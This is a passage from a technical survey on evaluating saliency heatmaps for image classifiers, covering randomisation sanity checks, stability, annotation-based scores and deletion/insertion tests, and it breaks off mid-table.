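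Binder and several of his co-authors also introduced LRP, so they have a stake in this debate, but their point about noise applies to any method. They accept that a heatmap should respond to the weights, and recommend using the test only to check whether it does. Their defence of partly similar heatmaps does not cover the bone-age example, because no trained weights remained to explain the similarity. A full reset is therefore the safest version of the test for disqualifying a method.

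### Shuffled labels and the choice of task

Adebayo and colleagues also tested whether heatmaps depend on what the network learned from its data. They shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it predicted the shuffled labels for more than 95% of the training images. The network can only do this by memorising the training images, and its accuracy on new images is no better than chance. Its heatmaps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels, but for some methods they remained similar.

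This experiment used only MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing). Repeating it on ImageNet would take a full training run. On CUB, a network that starts from ImageNet weights might memorise the shuffled species labels with little change to its lower layers, so an evaluator would have to train from scratch to get a clean comparison.

The images can also cause a method to fail this check. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that an MNIST image contains only the digit. A trained network should therefore rely on the digit, and an untrained one may respond to it too. The two heatmaps can then look alike even though the method depends on the network. ImageNet photographs often have a single object near the middle, which could have the same effect.

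They therefore built tasks in which only part of what stands out in the image is relevant to the label. In one, each image combined two small ImageNet photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the label always came from the first of two groups of classes. They trained a ResNet-18 on these pairs to about 77% accuracy. In their example, the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation both marked only the espresso for this network, but marked both halves for a random network and for an ImageNet network without the extra training. Guided Backpropagation therefore passed the test here, although it had failed elsewhere.

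These results are based on example heatmaps, and they do not make Guided Backpropagation safe for the bone-age network, where a doctor could learn nothing about the network's training from the heatmap. They do show that a method's failure is specific to the task. Yona and Greenfeld also conclude that the corrected test may be too easy to distinguish between existing methods. This problem is likely to be severe with CUB, whose photographs each show a single bird, so an evaluator could put two birds in one image and train the classifier to name only one.

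### Revised tests

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) offers two modifications of the Model Parameter Randomisation Test (MPRT) that deal mainly with noise. Smooth MPRT averages the heatmaps over many slightly altered copies of the photograph before comparing them, so that random dots largely cancel out. Efficient MPRT replaces the similarity measure with the heatmap's entropy, a measure of how disordered its scores are, computed once for the trained network and once after a full reset. The entropy should rise, because a random network has no learned features to organise the heatmap.

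An edge detector gives the same map for the trained and the randomized network, so its entropy does not rise. The entropy of random scores does not rise on average either, because they are fully disordered from the start. Efficient MPRT therefore avoids the flaw that lets noise score well on SSIM. However, it assumes that a trained network produces more orderly heatmaps than a random one, which may not be true of a classifier that relies on faint texture spread across the image. Neither modification changes the photographs, so Yona and Greenfeld's objection still applies.

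A method can also pass the original test after a small adjustment. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) introduces competition among labels, which compares the gradients of all the class scores and removes pixels that do not favour the chosen label. Gradient × Input and LRP then pass. This change may be a real improvement, but a random last layer also randomises the competition's outcome, which would lower the similarity by itself.

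Researchers still use the layer-by-layer test, and sometimes draw conclusions it doesn't support. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a new transformer called HiT and reports more similarity by Pearson correlation, which compares the scores themselves, than by rank correlation. The paper takes the low similarity to suggest that the marked regions are "indeed what the model sees", but the test supports only the claim that the heatmaps depend on the weights.

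### Stability under small changes to the photograph

A heatmap should change when the classifier does, but most researchers expect it to stay nearly the same when somebody adds a trace of noise to the photograph. The usual measure is max-sensitivity. Let $g(x)$ be the heatmap for photograph $x$, and let $N(x)$ contain the images that get the same label and differ from $x$ by at most $r$ in every pixel value. Then

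$$\mu_{\max}(x) = \max_{x' \in N(x)} \lVert g(x) - g(x') \rVert_2$$

The double bars stand for the square root of the summed squared differences between the two heatmaps. If three noisy copies of a sparrow photograph give distances of 0.1, 0.15 and 0.6, the max-sensitivity is 0.6, although the average is 0.28. The evaluator has to put all heatmaps on the same scale first, because dividing every score by ten would also divide the sensitivity by ten.

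A few random copies can easily miss the worst case. Sarpong and Commey cite work in which deliberate manipulation produced arbitrary heatmaps while barely changing the prediction. A low value from random noise therefore does not show that a heatmap is safe from such attacks.

A centred blob has a max-sensitivity of exactly zero, so stability alone is not evidence of quality. But the blob fails the weight test because it is the same for every network. Random scores drawn afresh each time pass the weight test but are highly unstable. Running both checks excludes both controls.

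Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, object that stability tests often measure the classifier's weaknesses instead of the attribution method's. In one of their examples, adding uniform noise of up to 0.05 per pixel changed the label of about half the copies, and noise of up to 0.06 changed 85%. Discarding the mislabelled copies isn't enough, because the class score can change a lot before the label does, and the heatmap should be allowed to change with the score.

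They therefore count two images as similar only if the images are close and the predicted class's scores differ by at most $\delta$. Their measure, Output Similarity-based Robustness, is the average distance between the heatmaps of such images. To find these images, they train a small image generator for each photograph, which takes about three minutes at 224 by 224 pixels. They tested the measure on MNIST, chest X-rays and CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs, with a well-trained and a badly trained network for each. On CIFAR10 the networks were 83.9% and 56.9% accurate. The average version of the older sensitivity measure ranked Integrated Gradients last on the better network and fourth on the worse one, while the new measure ranked the methods in the same order on both.

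That consistency is weaker support than it seems, since a measure of how smooth a method's heatmaps generally are might also rank the methods in the same order on every network. The limit $\delta$ is also loose. It is 5 in their examples, and if the other scores stay the same, a fall of 5 in a class's score lowers its probability from 0.99 to about 0.40. By their own argument, a heatmap could reasonably change over that range. A stable method was not necessarily faithful either, since SmoothGrad was the second most stable and had the lowest faithfulness score.

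The principle is still useful for fine-grained classifiers, but it needs a stricter condition. Suppose two sparrow species have scores of 5 and 4, and noise raises the second score to 4.9. The two photographs would count as similar under even a very small $\delta$, because the predicted species' score has not changed, but that species' probability has dropped from 0.73 to 0.52. An evaluator of a bird classifier should therefore also require the second species' score to stay close to its original value.

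## Comparing heatmaps with human annotations

Once a method's heatmaps are shown to depend on the classifier, the quickest way to score them is to compare them with boxes or outlines people have drawn. This comparison tests claims about plausibility, such as the photo archive's, better than claims about faithfulness.

### Four scores and a worked example

The pointing game uses only the heatmap's highest-scoring pixel. If this pixel lies inside the annotation, it counts as a hit, and the method's result is the share of photographs with a hit. Some evaluators also accept a pixel just outside the annotation. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) uses a tolerance of 15 pixels in its tests on ImageNet and Stanford Dogs.

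Intersection over union (IoU) compares areas. The evaluator picks a cut-off and selects every pixel that scores at least that much. If $A$ is the selected area and $G$ is the annotated area, then

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap G|}{|A \cup G|}$$

The localisation score turns IoU into a pass or a fail. The evaluator draws the tightest box around the selected region, and the heatmap passes if this box and the annotated box have an IoU above 0.5. The method's result is the share of photographs whose heatmaps pass.

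Relevance mass accuracy is the share of the positive score that falls inside the annotation. If $h_p$ is the heatmap's score at pixel $p$, then

$$\mathrm{RMA} = \frac{\sum_{p \in G} \max(h_p, 0)}{\sum_{p} \max(h_p, 0)}$$

Suppose an annotator has drawn a box of 100 by 100 pixels around a bird, and the heatmap consists of three nested squares. The innermost square has sides of 50 pixels, lies inside the box and scores 1. The middle square has sides of 110 pixels, encloses the whole box and scores 2/3 outside the innermost square. The largest square has sides of 160 pixels and scores 1/3 outside the middle square. All other pixels score 0.

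| Cut-off | Side of the selected square | IoU | Localisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 160 | 10,000 / 25,600 = 0.39 | Fail |
| 0.5 | 110 | 10,000 / 12,100 = 0.83 | Pass |
| 0.8 | 50 | 2,500 / 10,000 = 0.25 | Fail |

The same heatmap fails at a low cut-off, passes at an intermediate one and fails again at a high one. The pointing game and relevance mass need no cut-off. The heatmap scores a hit in the pointing game because its highest scores are inside the box, and its relevance mass is 7,500 / 13,400, or 0.56.

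Both of these scores can be perfect even when the heatmap matches the annotation poorly. A heatmap gets a perfect score in the pointing game if its peak is on the bird, even if everything else is on the branch. For relevance mass, a single bright dot inside the box is enough, although its IoU is almost zero.

### How the cut-off affects a ranking

Aksoy (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, used 500 photographs of skin lesions, 167 of them melanomas, to measure the effect of the cut-off. The photographs came from the HAM10000 dataset, which includes an outline of each lesion. The classifier was a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet and then trained to tell melanomas from other lesions. It was 91.75% accurate but found only 60% of the melanomas. Aksoy scaled the heatmaps of seven methods to between 0 and 1 and computed their IoU with the outlines at 19 cut-offs from 0.05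 to 0.95. The table gives the average IoU for five of the methods at three cut-offs, and the area under the full curve of IoU against cut-off.

| Method | IoU at 0.3 | IoU at 0.5 | IoU at 0.7 | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI | 0.278 | 0.233 | 0.148 | 0.184 |
| LIME | 0.157 | 0.157 | 0.157 | 0.141 |
| Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad | 0.198 | 0.110 | 0.054 | 0.117 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.186 | 0.127 | 0.067 | 0.115 |
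| Integrated Gradients | 0.090 | 0.042 | 0.020 | 0.061 |

XRAI combines Integrated Gradients attributions over whole regions of the image. LIME hides groups of neighbouring pixels and fits a linear model to the changes in output. LIME ranked fourth of the seven methods at a cut-off of 0.3, second at 0.5 and first at 0.7. The choice of cut-off alone could therefore have put LIME ahead of XRAI or behind Grad-CAM.

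Aksoy's headline claim, that the cut-off can alter rankings by over 200 percentage points, is stronger than these figures support. That number is the percentage difference between the area under the curve and the IoU at a single cut-off, not a change in rank. For Integrated Gradients, the area was 33% below the IoU at 0.3 and 203% above the IoU at 0.7, but the method came last every time.

LIME's score was probably constant because its heatmaps had only two levels, so every cut-off selected the same region. The other methods' IoU fell because higher cut-offs selected fewer pixels.

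Aksoy recommends the area under the curve because it does not depend on a single cut-off. The cut-offs run from 0.05 to 0.95, so the maximum area is 0.9 rather than 1, and LIME's area is exactly 0.9 times its IoU. The area also depends on how a method spaces out its scores. In the worked example, cubing every score keeps the pixels in the same order but lowers the area from about 0.46 to 0.37.

Pixel average precision (PxAP) depends only on the order. Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*, define it with two quantities at each cut-off $\tau_l$: the precision $P$, which is the share of selected pixels that lie on the object, and the recall $R$, which is the share of the object's pixels that the cut-off selects. They pool the pixels of all test images and lower the cut-off step by step:

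$$\mathrm{PxAP} = \sum_{l} P(\tau_l)\,\big(R(\tau_l) - R(\tau_{l-1})\big)$$

In the worked example, the smallest square has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.25. The middle square has a precision of 0.83 and a recall of 1, so the largest square adds no recall. PxAP is therefore 1 × 0.25 + 0.83 × 0.75 = 0.87, with or without the cubing.

PxAP requires outlines, but CUB's standard annotation is a box. For boxes, Choe and colleagues use MaxBoxAcc, which is a method's localisation score at the single cut-off that gives the best result over the whole dataset. A later version averages the results for required IoUs of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, so that methods also get credit for rough boxes and very exact ones. It also considers all the regions that a cut-off selects, while the original uses only the largest.

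Finding the best cut-off requires annotations, so these scores are an upper limit on what a method can do without them. In *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, Murtaza, Belharbi and colleagues (2024) found that localisation on ImageNet and CUB declined significantly when they selected the network using only class labels and set the cut-off from the image itself. Replacing the human boxes with automatically generated ones restored performance to a comparable level.

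### Localisation methods retested on birds and ImageNet

Beyond proposing a new score, Choe and colleagues wanted to know whether several years of published progress in weakly supervised localisation was real. In this field, researchers train a network on class labels alone and then use its heatmaps to draw boxes around objects. The field started with class activation mapping (CAM), a forerunner of Grad-CAM, and later papers reported large gains over it. On CUB, the share of photographs with both the right label and a good enough box rose from 49.4% to 62.3%, and on ImageNet from 43.6% to 48.7%.

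The papers used different cut-offs. *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (Choe, Oh and colleagues, 2020), a longer version of the work, lists how each one chose its own. CAM used 0.2 of the highest score, and a method called CutMix used 0.15. One team searched over a range of values, and another chose a value after "observing a few qualitative results". Some teams also used test-set results to choose other settings. Human annotations therefore influenced methods that were supposed to work without them.

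For the retest, Choe and colleagues chose every method's settings using the same small set of annotated images. For CUB, they collected 1,000 new bird photographs from Flickr, about five per species, and drew the boxes themselves. For ImageNet, they drew boxes on ten extra images per class. They tried 30 random combinations of settings for each method and used the test images only for the final result. They scored the heatmap for the true class, so a wrong prediction by the classifier could not lower a method's localisation score.

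Under these conditions, none of the five newer methods was much better than CAM, which was still the best on ImageNet. A network trained directly on the ten annotated images per class did better than all of them. Much of the reported progress had apparently come from better cut-offs and more tuning.

Localisation also has a different goal from explanation. CAM tends to mark only the most distinctive part of an object, such as a bird's head, and the newer methods were designed to spread the heatmap over the rest. Several did so by hiding parts of the images during training. A classifier trained this way may use more of the bird. In that case, a higher localisation score reflects a change in the classifier and doesn't show whether the heatmaps explain it any better.

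### Eight annotated datasets

Annotations can take forms other than object boxes. *Saliency-Bench* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) assembled eight datasets with a region marked as the expected explanation. People marked the region in five of them, which cover photographs of men and women, natural and urban scenes, lung nodules, pancreatic tumours, and banned items in luggage X-rays. For the other three (pets, actions and everyday objects), the researchers took outlines from existing datasets or extracted the foreground. They tested six methods on two convolutional networks, ResNet-18 and VGG-19. The table shows IoU and then the pointing game score for three of the methods on ResNet-18.

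| Dataset | Grad-CAM | Integrated Gradients | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets, 37 breeds | 0.16 / 0.32 | 0.18 / 0.25 | 0.19 / 0.37 |
| Everyday objects, 20 classes | 0.50 / 0.22 | 0.52 / 0.33 | 0.54 / 0.26 |
| Luggage X-rays | 0.12 / 0.70 | 0.14 / 0.62 | 0.15 / 0.63 |
| Men and women | 0.13 / 0.31 | 0.34 / 0.21 | 0.34 / 0.33 |

The two scores often rank the methods differently. On the luggage X-rays, Grad-CAM had the highest pointing score of the six methods and the lowest IoU. On the photographs of men and women, Integrated Gradients had the highest IoU and the lowest pointing score. The correlation between the two scores on ResNet-18 ranged from 0.09 for Gradient × Input to 0.85 for Integrated Gradients. The claim that a method agrees with human annotations is therefore too vague to test unless the evaluator names the score.

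RISE had the highest IoU on five of the eight datasets with ResNet-18. Zhang and colleagues name RISE and Grad-CAM as the most reliable methods, but their results don't support choosing Grad-CAM, which had the lowest IoU on six of the eight.

The results for everyday objects are also hard to reconcile with each other. An average IoU of 0.50 means that, on average, at least half of the selected region lay on the object, so a point chosen at random from that region would miss the object at most half the time. The highest point of the Grad-CAM heatmap missed it in 78% of the photographs.

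The pet photographs from the Oxford-IIIT Pet dataset are the closest Saliency-Bench comes to a fine-grained test. Zhang and colleagues justify using the animal's outline by arguing that a person might mark it when asked why a picture shows a dog or a cat. That is reasonable for telling dogs from cats, but someone asked to tell two breeds of terrier apart would more likely point to the ears or the coat. The outline includes these features but doesn't show which ones distinguish the breeds.

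Zhang and colleagues also used the attention values of a Vision Transformer as heatmaps. On the pet images, these heatmaps had an IoU of 0.31, compared with 0.19 for RISE on ResNet-18. Both the classifier and the heatmap method changed, so either could explain the difference.

Pointing-game scores can vary widely between attribution methods even when the classifier is the same. In *Where Not to Learn*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained CLIP further on photographs from Saliency-Bench and ran the pointing game with three methods. The hit rate was 24% with RISE, 34% with the gradient-based Grad-ECLIP, and 46% with LIMA, which searches for a small set of regions that preserves the prediction. None of these figures alone establishes how often CLIP relied on the annotated object.

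### Large objects and small features

Random heatmaps, used as controls, can score surprisingly well in the pointing game and on relevance mass. In *Hidden Monotonicity*, Zimmermann and Loho (2026) included them in a test on 566 ImageNet-S photographs from 50 classes. In the pointing game, the random heatmaps hit the object in 44% to 46% of the photographs, and their relevance mass was 0.425. Grad-CAM on ResNet-18 hit the object in 94.5% of the photographs, but its relevance mass was only 0.554.

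Murphy and Shrestha measured a relevance mass of 49% for the plain gradient on ResNet-50, using a wider selection of ImageNet-S photographs. Compared with the numbers above, that may be only slightly better than chance. The same method reached 42% on a Vision Transformer. Their best results were 61% on ResNet-50 and 55% on the Vision Transformer. The comparison is rough because the objects in their photographs may differ in size, and they left out photographs in which the object's outline covered 2% of the image or less.

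Bird photographs can make good scores even easier to earn. Suppose a bird's box is 80% as wide and 80% as high as the image. It then fills 64% of the image, with these consequences:

- A random point hits the box 64% of the time. If the image is 224 pixels wide and the box is centred, accepting near misses of up to 15 pixels raises this to about 87%.
- A heatmap that gives every pixel the same positive score has a relevance mass of 0.64.
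- Selecting the entire image gives an IoU of 0.64, which counts as a successful localisation.

None of these heatmaps contains information about the bird or the classifier. A centred blob would score even higher in the pointing game, so evaluators should report the control maps' scores alongside the method's scores on the same photographs.

A box around the bird also cannot show whether the classifier used the beak, since a heatmap peak on the belly counts as a hit too. On Stanford Dogs, Nguyen and colleagues noticed that heatmaps often marked a coarse region of the dog's body without picking out a feature that could explain the breed.

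IoU can even rank a better explanation below a worse one. Suppose the classifier relies on the song sparrow's 12-pixel-wide breast spot, and a heatmap marks exactly that spot. The spot covers about 144 pixels and the bird's box about 32,000, so the heatmap's IoU is less than 0.005, while a heatmap that selects the entire image gets 0.64.

CUB's part locations allow a stricter pointing game. For example, an evaluator could require the heatmap's peak to fall within 15 pixels of the beak. A random point in a 224 × 224 pixel image would fall that close only about 1.4% of the time. But the smaller target requires a stronger assumption about what the classifier should use, so a miss has more possible causes, and the classifier may have recognised the species by its wing bars. Part locations are more useful for testing explanations that name a part, such as those from some prototype classifiers.

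### When the classifier uses the background

A high score on any of these measures shows that the heatmap matches the annotator's judgment about where to look. That is enough for the photo archive if the method also beats the controls, but not for the team with the bird classifier. A heatmap that accurately shows what the classifier used can still score badly, like the one on the cross in the X-ray.

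Choe and colleagues describe when this must happen. They treat an image as a collection of patches, such as a duck's head, its feet, and water. Suppose a patch showing a duck's head has a 0.95 probability of coming from a duck photograph, a patch of water 0.8, and a patch of webbed feet 0.6. Water scores higher than feet because many other birds have webbed feet, while most of the water in this dataset surrounds ducks.

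A heatmap that gave each patch its exact probability would be a correct account of the evidence. It would still fail as an outline of the duck. A cut-off of 0.9 selects only the head, 0.7 adds the water but not the feet, and 0.5 selects everything. Choe and colleagues prove that a perfect cut-off exists only if every part of the object is at least as strongly associated with the class as every part of the background. For feet and water, this condition is

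$$\alpha = \frac{p(\text{duck} \mid \text{feet})}{p(\text{duck} \mid \text{water})} \ge 1$$

and in the example $\alpha$ is 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75.

One remedy they suggest is to add photographs of water without ducks. If 800 of 1,000 water patches come from duck photographs, adding 1,000 water patches from photographs without ducks lowers the probability of a duck given a water patch from 0.8 to 0.4. A cut-off of 0.5 then selects the head and feet but not the water. The score improves even though the attribution method is the same, because water is a less useful cue for a classifier trained on the larger dataset.

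Another way to raise the score is to penalise the classifier during training whenever its heatmaps mark something outside the object. Chen and colleagues compared several such procedures on ImageNet-S. XIL raised a Vision Transformer's hit rate in the pointing game from 87% to 91%, while its accuracy fell from 79% to 70%. The background may have contained evidence the classifier needed, or the penalty may have disrupted training in some other way. Chen and colleagues' own procedure raised the hit rate by less than one percentage point and left the accuracy about the same. They caution that a higher hit rate does not prove that the classifier has come to rely on the object.

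## Removing and restoring pixels

If a heatmap is faithful, covering the regions it marks should change the classifier's output. An evaluator can test this without annotations or looking inside the network. The two main versions of this test are deletion and insertion. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) call them the most popular measures of faithfulness, but also give several reasons to distrust them.

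### Deletion and insertion

Both tests are forms of pixel flipping. The evaluator ranks the pixels by their heatmap scores, replaces them in that order with a fill value such as grey or blur, and records the probability of the target class after each step. Deletion starts with the most important pixels, and its score is the area under the resulting curve. If $p_0$ is the probability for the untouched photograph and $p_k$ is the probability after step $k$ of $K$ equal steps, then

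$$\mathrm{Deletion} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{p_{k-1} + p_k}{2}$$

Suppose an evaluator compares two heatmaps for the same sparrow photograph and records the probability at five equally spaced points:

| Share of pixels removed | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.29 |
| Heatmap B | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.46 |

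For heatmap A, the averages of neighbouring probabilities are 0.65, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, and their mean is 0.29. A lower score is better, because the probability falls quickly when the heatmap highlights the pixels that matter. Some papers instead average the recorded probabilities directly, which gives 0.32 for A and leaves B at 0.46. The two rules give nearly the same score when the steps are small.

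The insertion test starts with an image that consists only of the fill and restores the most important pixels first. The score is again the area under the curve, but here higher is better. Petsiuk and colleagues, who popularised both tests, used a fill of zero for deletion and blur for insertion. Many later papers subtract the deletion score from the insertion score to get a single number.

The deletion and insertion tests can favour different heatmaps. If a classifier can identify a bird from either its head or its wing, the probability stays high during deletion until both are gone, but rises during insertion as soon as one is back. A heatmap that ranks the whole head above the wing can therefore do well on insertion and poorly on deletion.

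Deletion and insertion use only the heatmap's ranking of the pixels. If the heatmap has negative scores, the evaluator must decide where to rank them, and this choice can change the result. Murphy and Shrestha computed insertion minus deletion for eight methods on ResNet-50. When they ranked pixels by absolute score, Blur-IG, a version of Integrated Gradients that gradually sharpens a blurred photograph, came first with 0.199. When they ranked only the positive scores, it came fifth with 0.085, and SmoothGrad fell from fourth to seventh.

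The size of the steps matters on fine-grained data. Poolpol and colleagues recorded the output after replacing each 5% of the image. In a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, each step replaces about 2,500 pixels, while the song sparrow's breast spot covers about 144. A heatmap that marks only the spot could therefore have nearly the same curve as one that marks the whole breast. The sample protocol for the bird classifier has the same limitation because it covers a tenth of the photograph at once. Testing whether the classifier used the spot requires much smaller steps at the start.

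### Average Drop and sensitivity-n

Average Drop keeps the important pixels and suppresses the rest. The evaluator scales the heatmap to between 0 and 1 and multiplies the photograph by it, so that regions with low scores fade into the fill. If $p_i$ is the probability of the target class for photograph $i$ and $o_i$ is the probability for the faded version, then over $N$ photographs

$$\mathrm{Average\ Drop} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\max(0,\; p_i - o_i)}{p_i}$$

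A lower Average Drop is better. If the probability falls from 0.8 to 0.6 on one photograph and rises from 0.5 to 0.7 on another, the drops are 25% and 0%, and the Average Drop is 12.5%. Papers often also report the share of photographs whose probability rises, which is 50% here.

Average Drop depends on the size of the scores as well as their order, so it can disagree with deletion and insertion. In *Learn to Rank*, Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026) tested several methods on all 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs with a Vision Transformer. One method, MDA, searches for the best order of image patches separately for each photograph. It beat Integrated Gradients on insertion minus deletion (0.456 to 0.369) but did worse on Average Drop (49% to 23%, where lower is better). Average Drop also rewards heatmaps that keep nearly everything, because a map with a score of 1 at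 every pixel leaves the photograph unchanged and gets a perfect result.

Sensitivity-n tests whether the scores predict how much the output will change. The evaluator draws many random sets of $n$ pixels. For each set $T$, they add up the heatmap's scores $h_i$ and record how much the class score $S_c$ falls when the fill replaces those pixels. The result is the correlation between the two quantities over all the sets:

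$$\mathrm{corr}_T\Big(\sum_{i \in T} h_i,\;\; S_c(x) - S_c(x_{-T})\Big)$$

Here $x_{-T}$ is the photograph with the pixels in $T$ replaced. Suppose the pixel scores in each of three sets add up to 0.5, 0.2 and −0.1, respectively. If replacing the first set lowers the class score by 2.0, replacing the second lowers it by 0.9, and replacing the third raises it by 0.5, the correlation between the sums and the drops in class score is almost 1.

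Real heatmaps score far below this. In Murphy and Shrestha's tests, the best method scored 0.08 on both ResNet-50 and a Vision Transformer, and the plain gradient scored about zero. The test itself is probably part of the problem, because it assumes that the effects of separate pixels add up, but a network's response to one pixel usually depends on the pixels around it.

### How the fill value can decide the winner

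Networks usually receive pixel values that have been shifted so that an average grey is close to 0. Suppose grey is 0 and black is −1, and a model with two pixels computes $3a + b$ for an image with $a = 0.1$ and $b = 1$. The fall in output depends on the fill:

| Fill | Fall from covering $a$ | Fall from covering $b$ | Pixel to remove first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey (0) | 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 | 1 × 1 = 1.0 | $b$ |
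| Black (−1) | 3 × 1.1 = 3.3 | 1 × 2 = 2.0 | $a$ |

The plain gradient gives $a$ a score of 3 and $b$ a score of 1, so it removes $a$ first and gets the better deletion score with a black fill. Gradient × Input gives them 0.3 and 1.0, so it removes $b$ first and gets the better deletion score with a grey fill. The model and both heatmaps are the same in each test, but the ranking changes because black and grey fills alter the image differently.

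In any linear model, replacing a pixel's value $x_i$ with a fill value $r_i$ lowers the output by $w_i(x_i - r_i)$, where $w_i$ is the pixel's weight. If there are $d$ pixels and the evaluator removes one at a time, the first removal lowers the output at all $d$ recorded steps, the second at $d - 1$ steps, and so on. Removing pixels in decreasing order of $w_i(x_i - r_i)$ therefore gives the best deletion score. Picard and colleagues use this argument to prove that with a fill of zero, Gradient × Input, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and RISE all produce this order.

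They also claim that the plain gradient and SmoothGrad are optimal when the fill adds random noise between 0 and 1 to each pixel. Their proof has a sign error. Such noise raises a pixel by 0.5 on average, so altering a pixel with a large positive weight raises the output. Starting with the largest weights therefore gives the worst deletion score. The plain gradient would be optimal if the fill lowered every pixel by the same amount. Their broader conclusion, that the fill can determine which method is best even for a linear model, is still correct, as the two-pixel example shows.

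Picard and colleagues then tested more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet-50, using over 2,000 ImageNet photographs. Their eleven fills included solid colours, random noise, shuffled pixels, and images with scrambled frequencies. The methods' ranking by deletion score varied greatly with the fill, and results were similar on a Vision Transformer. The ranking by insertion score was much more stable on the ResNet-50 and somewhat less so on the transformer.

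Other recent results suggest that the problem is less severe with a narrower choice of fills. Schinagl and colleagues compared nine methods, one of them in two versions, using a black image, the average ImageNet colour, and a blurred copy of the photograph as fills. The deletion ranking for the predicted class was the same across the three fills, except that two neighbouring methods swapped places once. The ranking by Average Drop was less stable. TIS, which removes patches from a transformer's input, came first with black and blur, but ViT-CX, another patch-based method, came first with the average colour.

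The two papers tested different methods as well as different fills, so it is unclear how much of the instability comes from noise and shuffling. The three smooth fills might also all distort the ranking in the same way, so their agreement doesn't show that the ranking is right.

Using different fills for deletion and insertion can reverse the ranking of two explanation methods, even when both fills are familiar. In *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) compared RISE and Integrated Gradients on a ConvNeXt. In a side experiment that apparently used the same fill for both curves, RISE had the higher insertion minus deletion score with noise, zero and blur. The main experiment used zero for deletion and blur for insertion, and Integrated Gradients scored higher, 0.332 to 0.253.

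None of these experiments used fine-grained data, where a fill may add evidence for one class while removing evidence for another. A black patch on a sparrow's breast could look like the dark spot of a song sparrow. Blurring a streaked breast makes it look plain, which may be a feature of another species. Evaluators of bird classifiers should therefore use at least two fills.

### Unfamiliar images

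A photograph with a third of its pixels painted black is an out-of-distribution image, unlike any of the classifier's training images. If the probability of "song sparrow" falls, the removed pixels may have contained evidence the classifier was using, or the classifier may respond unpredictably to unfamiliar images. The deletion curve cannot distinguish between these causes. Researchers have tried to separate them, for example by retraining the classifier on altered images.

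Grad-CAM did hardly better than a random order when Poolpol and colleagues covered breast MRI scans with black, probably because the fill was unfamiliar to the classifier. The black was far darker than any real pixel in the scans. The other methods also did hardly better than a random order, and all the deletion scores were between 0.346 and 0.358. The classifier had three labels, so a network with no preference among them would give each a probability of 0.333. The output had probably dropped close to that level after the first few patches, regardless of which patches they were.

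Grad-CAM scored 0.323 and the random order scored 0.476 when the fill was each scan's lowest intensity, so the test separated them. The classifier was only 57% accurate, and it is uncertain how far these results apply to stronger classifiers or to photographs.

Insertion is more prone to this problem than deletion because it starts with an image that is all fill. Picard and colleagues measured each altered image's unfamiliarity as its distance from the nearest training image in the network's internal features. On average, about 80% of the insertion score came from out-of-distribution images, while most of the deletion score came from images closer to the training data.

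They think this also explains why insertion rankings are so stable. The method that restores a recognisable image in the fewest steps ranks first, and that is usually the same method whatever the fill. If they are right, the stability doesn't show that the insertion score reflects what the classifier used in the original photograph. Subtracting the deletion score doesn't solve the problem, because the difference was still unstable when they compared 12 methods across 10 fills.

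A fill that looks empty to a person may still carry information for a network. When Picard and colleagues gave a ResNet-50 images made entirely of fill, it confidently assigned a class to most of them. Any evaluator can easily repeat this check. Picard and colleagues argue that a good fill should remove information while keeping the image familiar to the network. But among the usual fills, those that removed more information also made the images less familiar.

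A generative model can fill in removed pixels realistically, but it may restore the evidence the classifier uses. For the classifier that recognises huskies by the snow, the model would fill in snow whether the snow or the dog was removed. A correct heatmap would then get a poor deletion score because the evidence would still be in the image.

Picard and colleagues propose computing a separate fill for each network. Let $f_\ell(x)$ be the activations that enter the network's last layer when it receives image $x$. Their fill is the image that brings these activations as close to zero as possible:

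$$x^* = \arg\min_x \lVert f_\ell(x) \rVert_2^2$$

If the activations are exactly zero, the class scores equal the last layer's biases, which don't depend on the image. To keep the fill similar to a natural photograph, the search fixes the amplitude of each spatial frequency at its average in the training data and adjusts only the phase. The resulting images look very different for different networks.

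In their tests, this fill removed information more effectively than the usual fills while staying closer to the training data. This is a better compromise, but there were no correct heatmaps to compare with, so the tests don't establish that the fill ranks attribution methods more accurately. The search may also stop before finding the best image. Even if the fill resembles the training data as a whole image, a sparrow with patches of it on the breast may not.

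### Methods trained on the test

An explanation method can be trained to achieve a good deletion or insertion score. Møller and colleagues do this with Ra-NEM, a second network that produces a heatmap from the classifier's internal activations. In training, the program picks a random number $k$, keeps the $k$ pixels that Ra-NEM rates highest, and replaces the rest with zeros, blur or noise. It then adjusts Ra-NEM to increase the probability of the class that the classifier originally predicted. Because $k$ varies, Ra-NEM has to learn to rank all the pixels.

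A tiny change in a pixel's score usually leaves the top $k$ pixels unchanged, so selecting them provides no useful gradient for training. Møller and colleagues add random noise to the scores before sorting them and use a smooth approximation of the cut-off to compute the gradient. They trained on 10,000 ImageNet photographs and tested on 1,000 others. The table gives the insertion score minus the deletion score for five methods.

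| Method | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt | VGG16 | Vision Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ra-NEM | 0.607 | 0.468 | 0.395 | 0.506 |
| NEMt | 0.505 | 0.440 | 0.304 | 0.443 |
| RISE | 0.568 | 0.253 | 0.532 | 0.336 |
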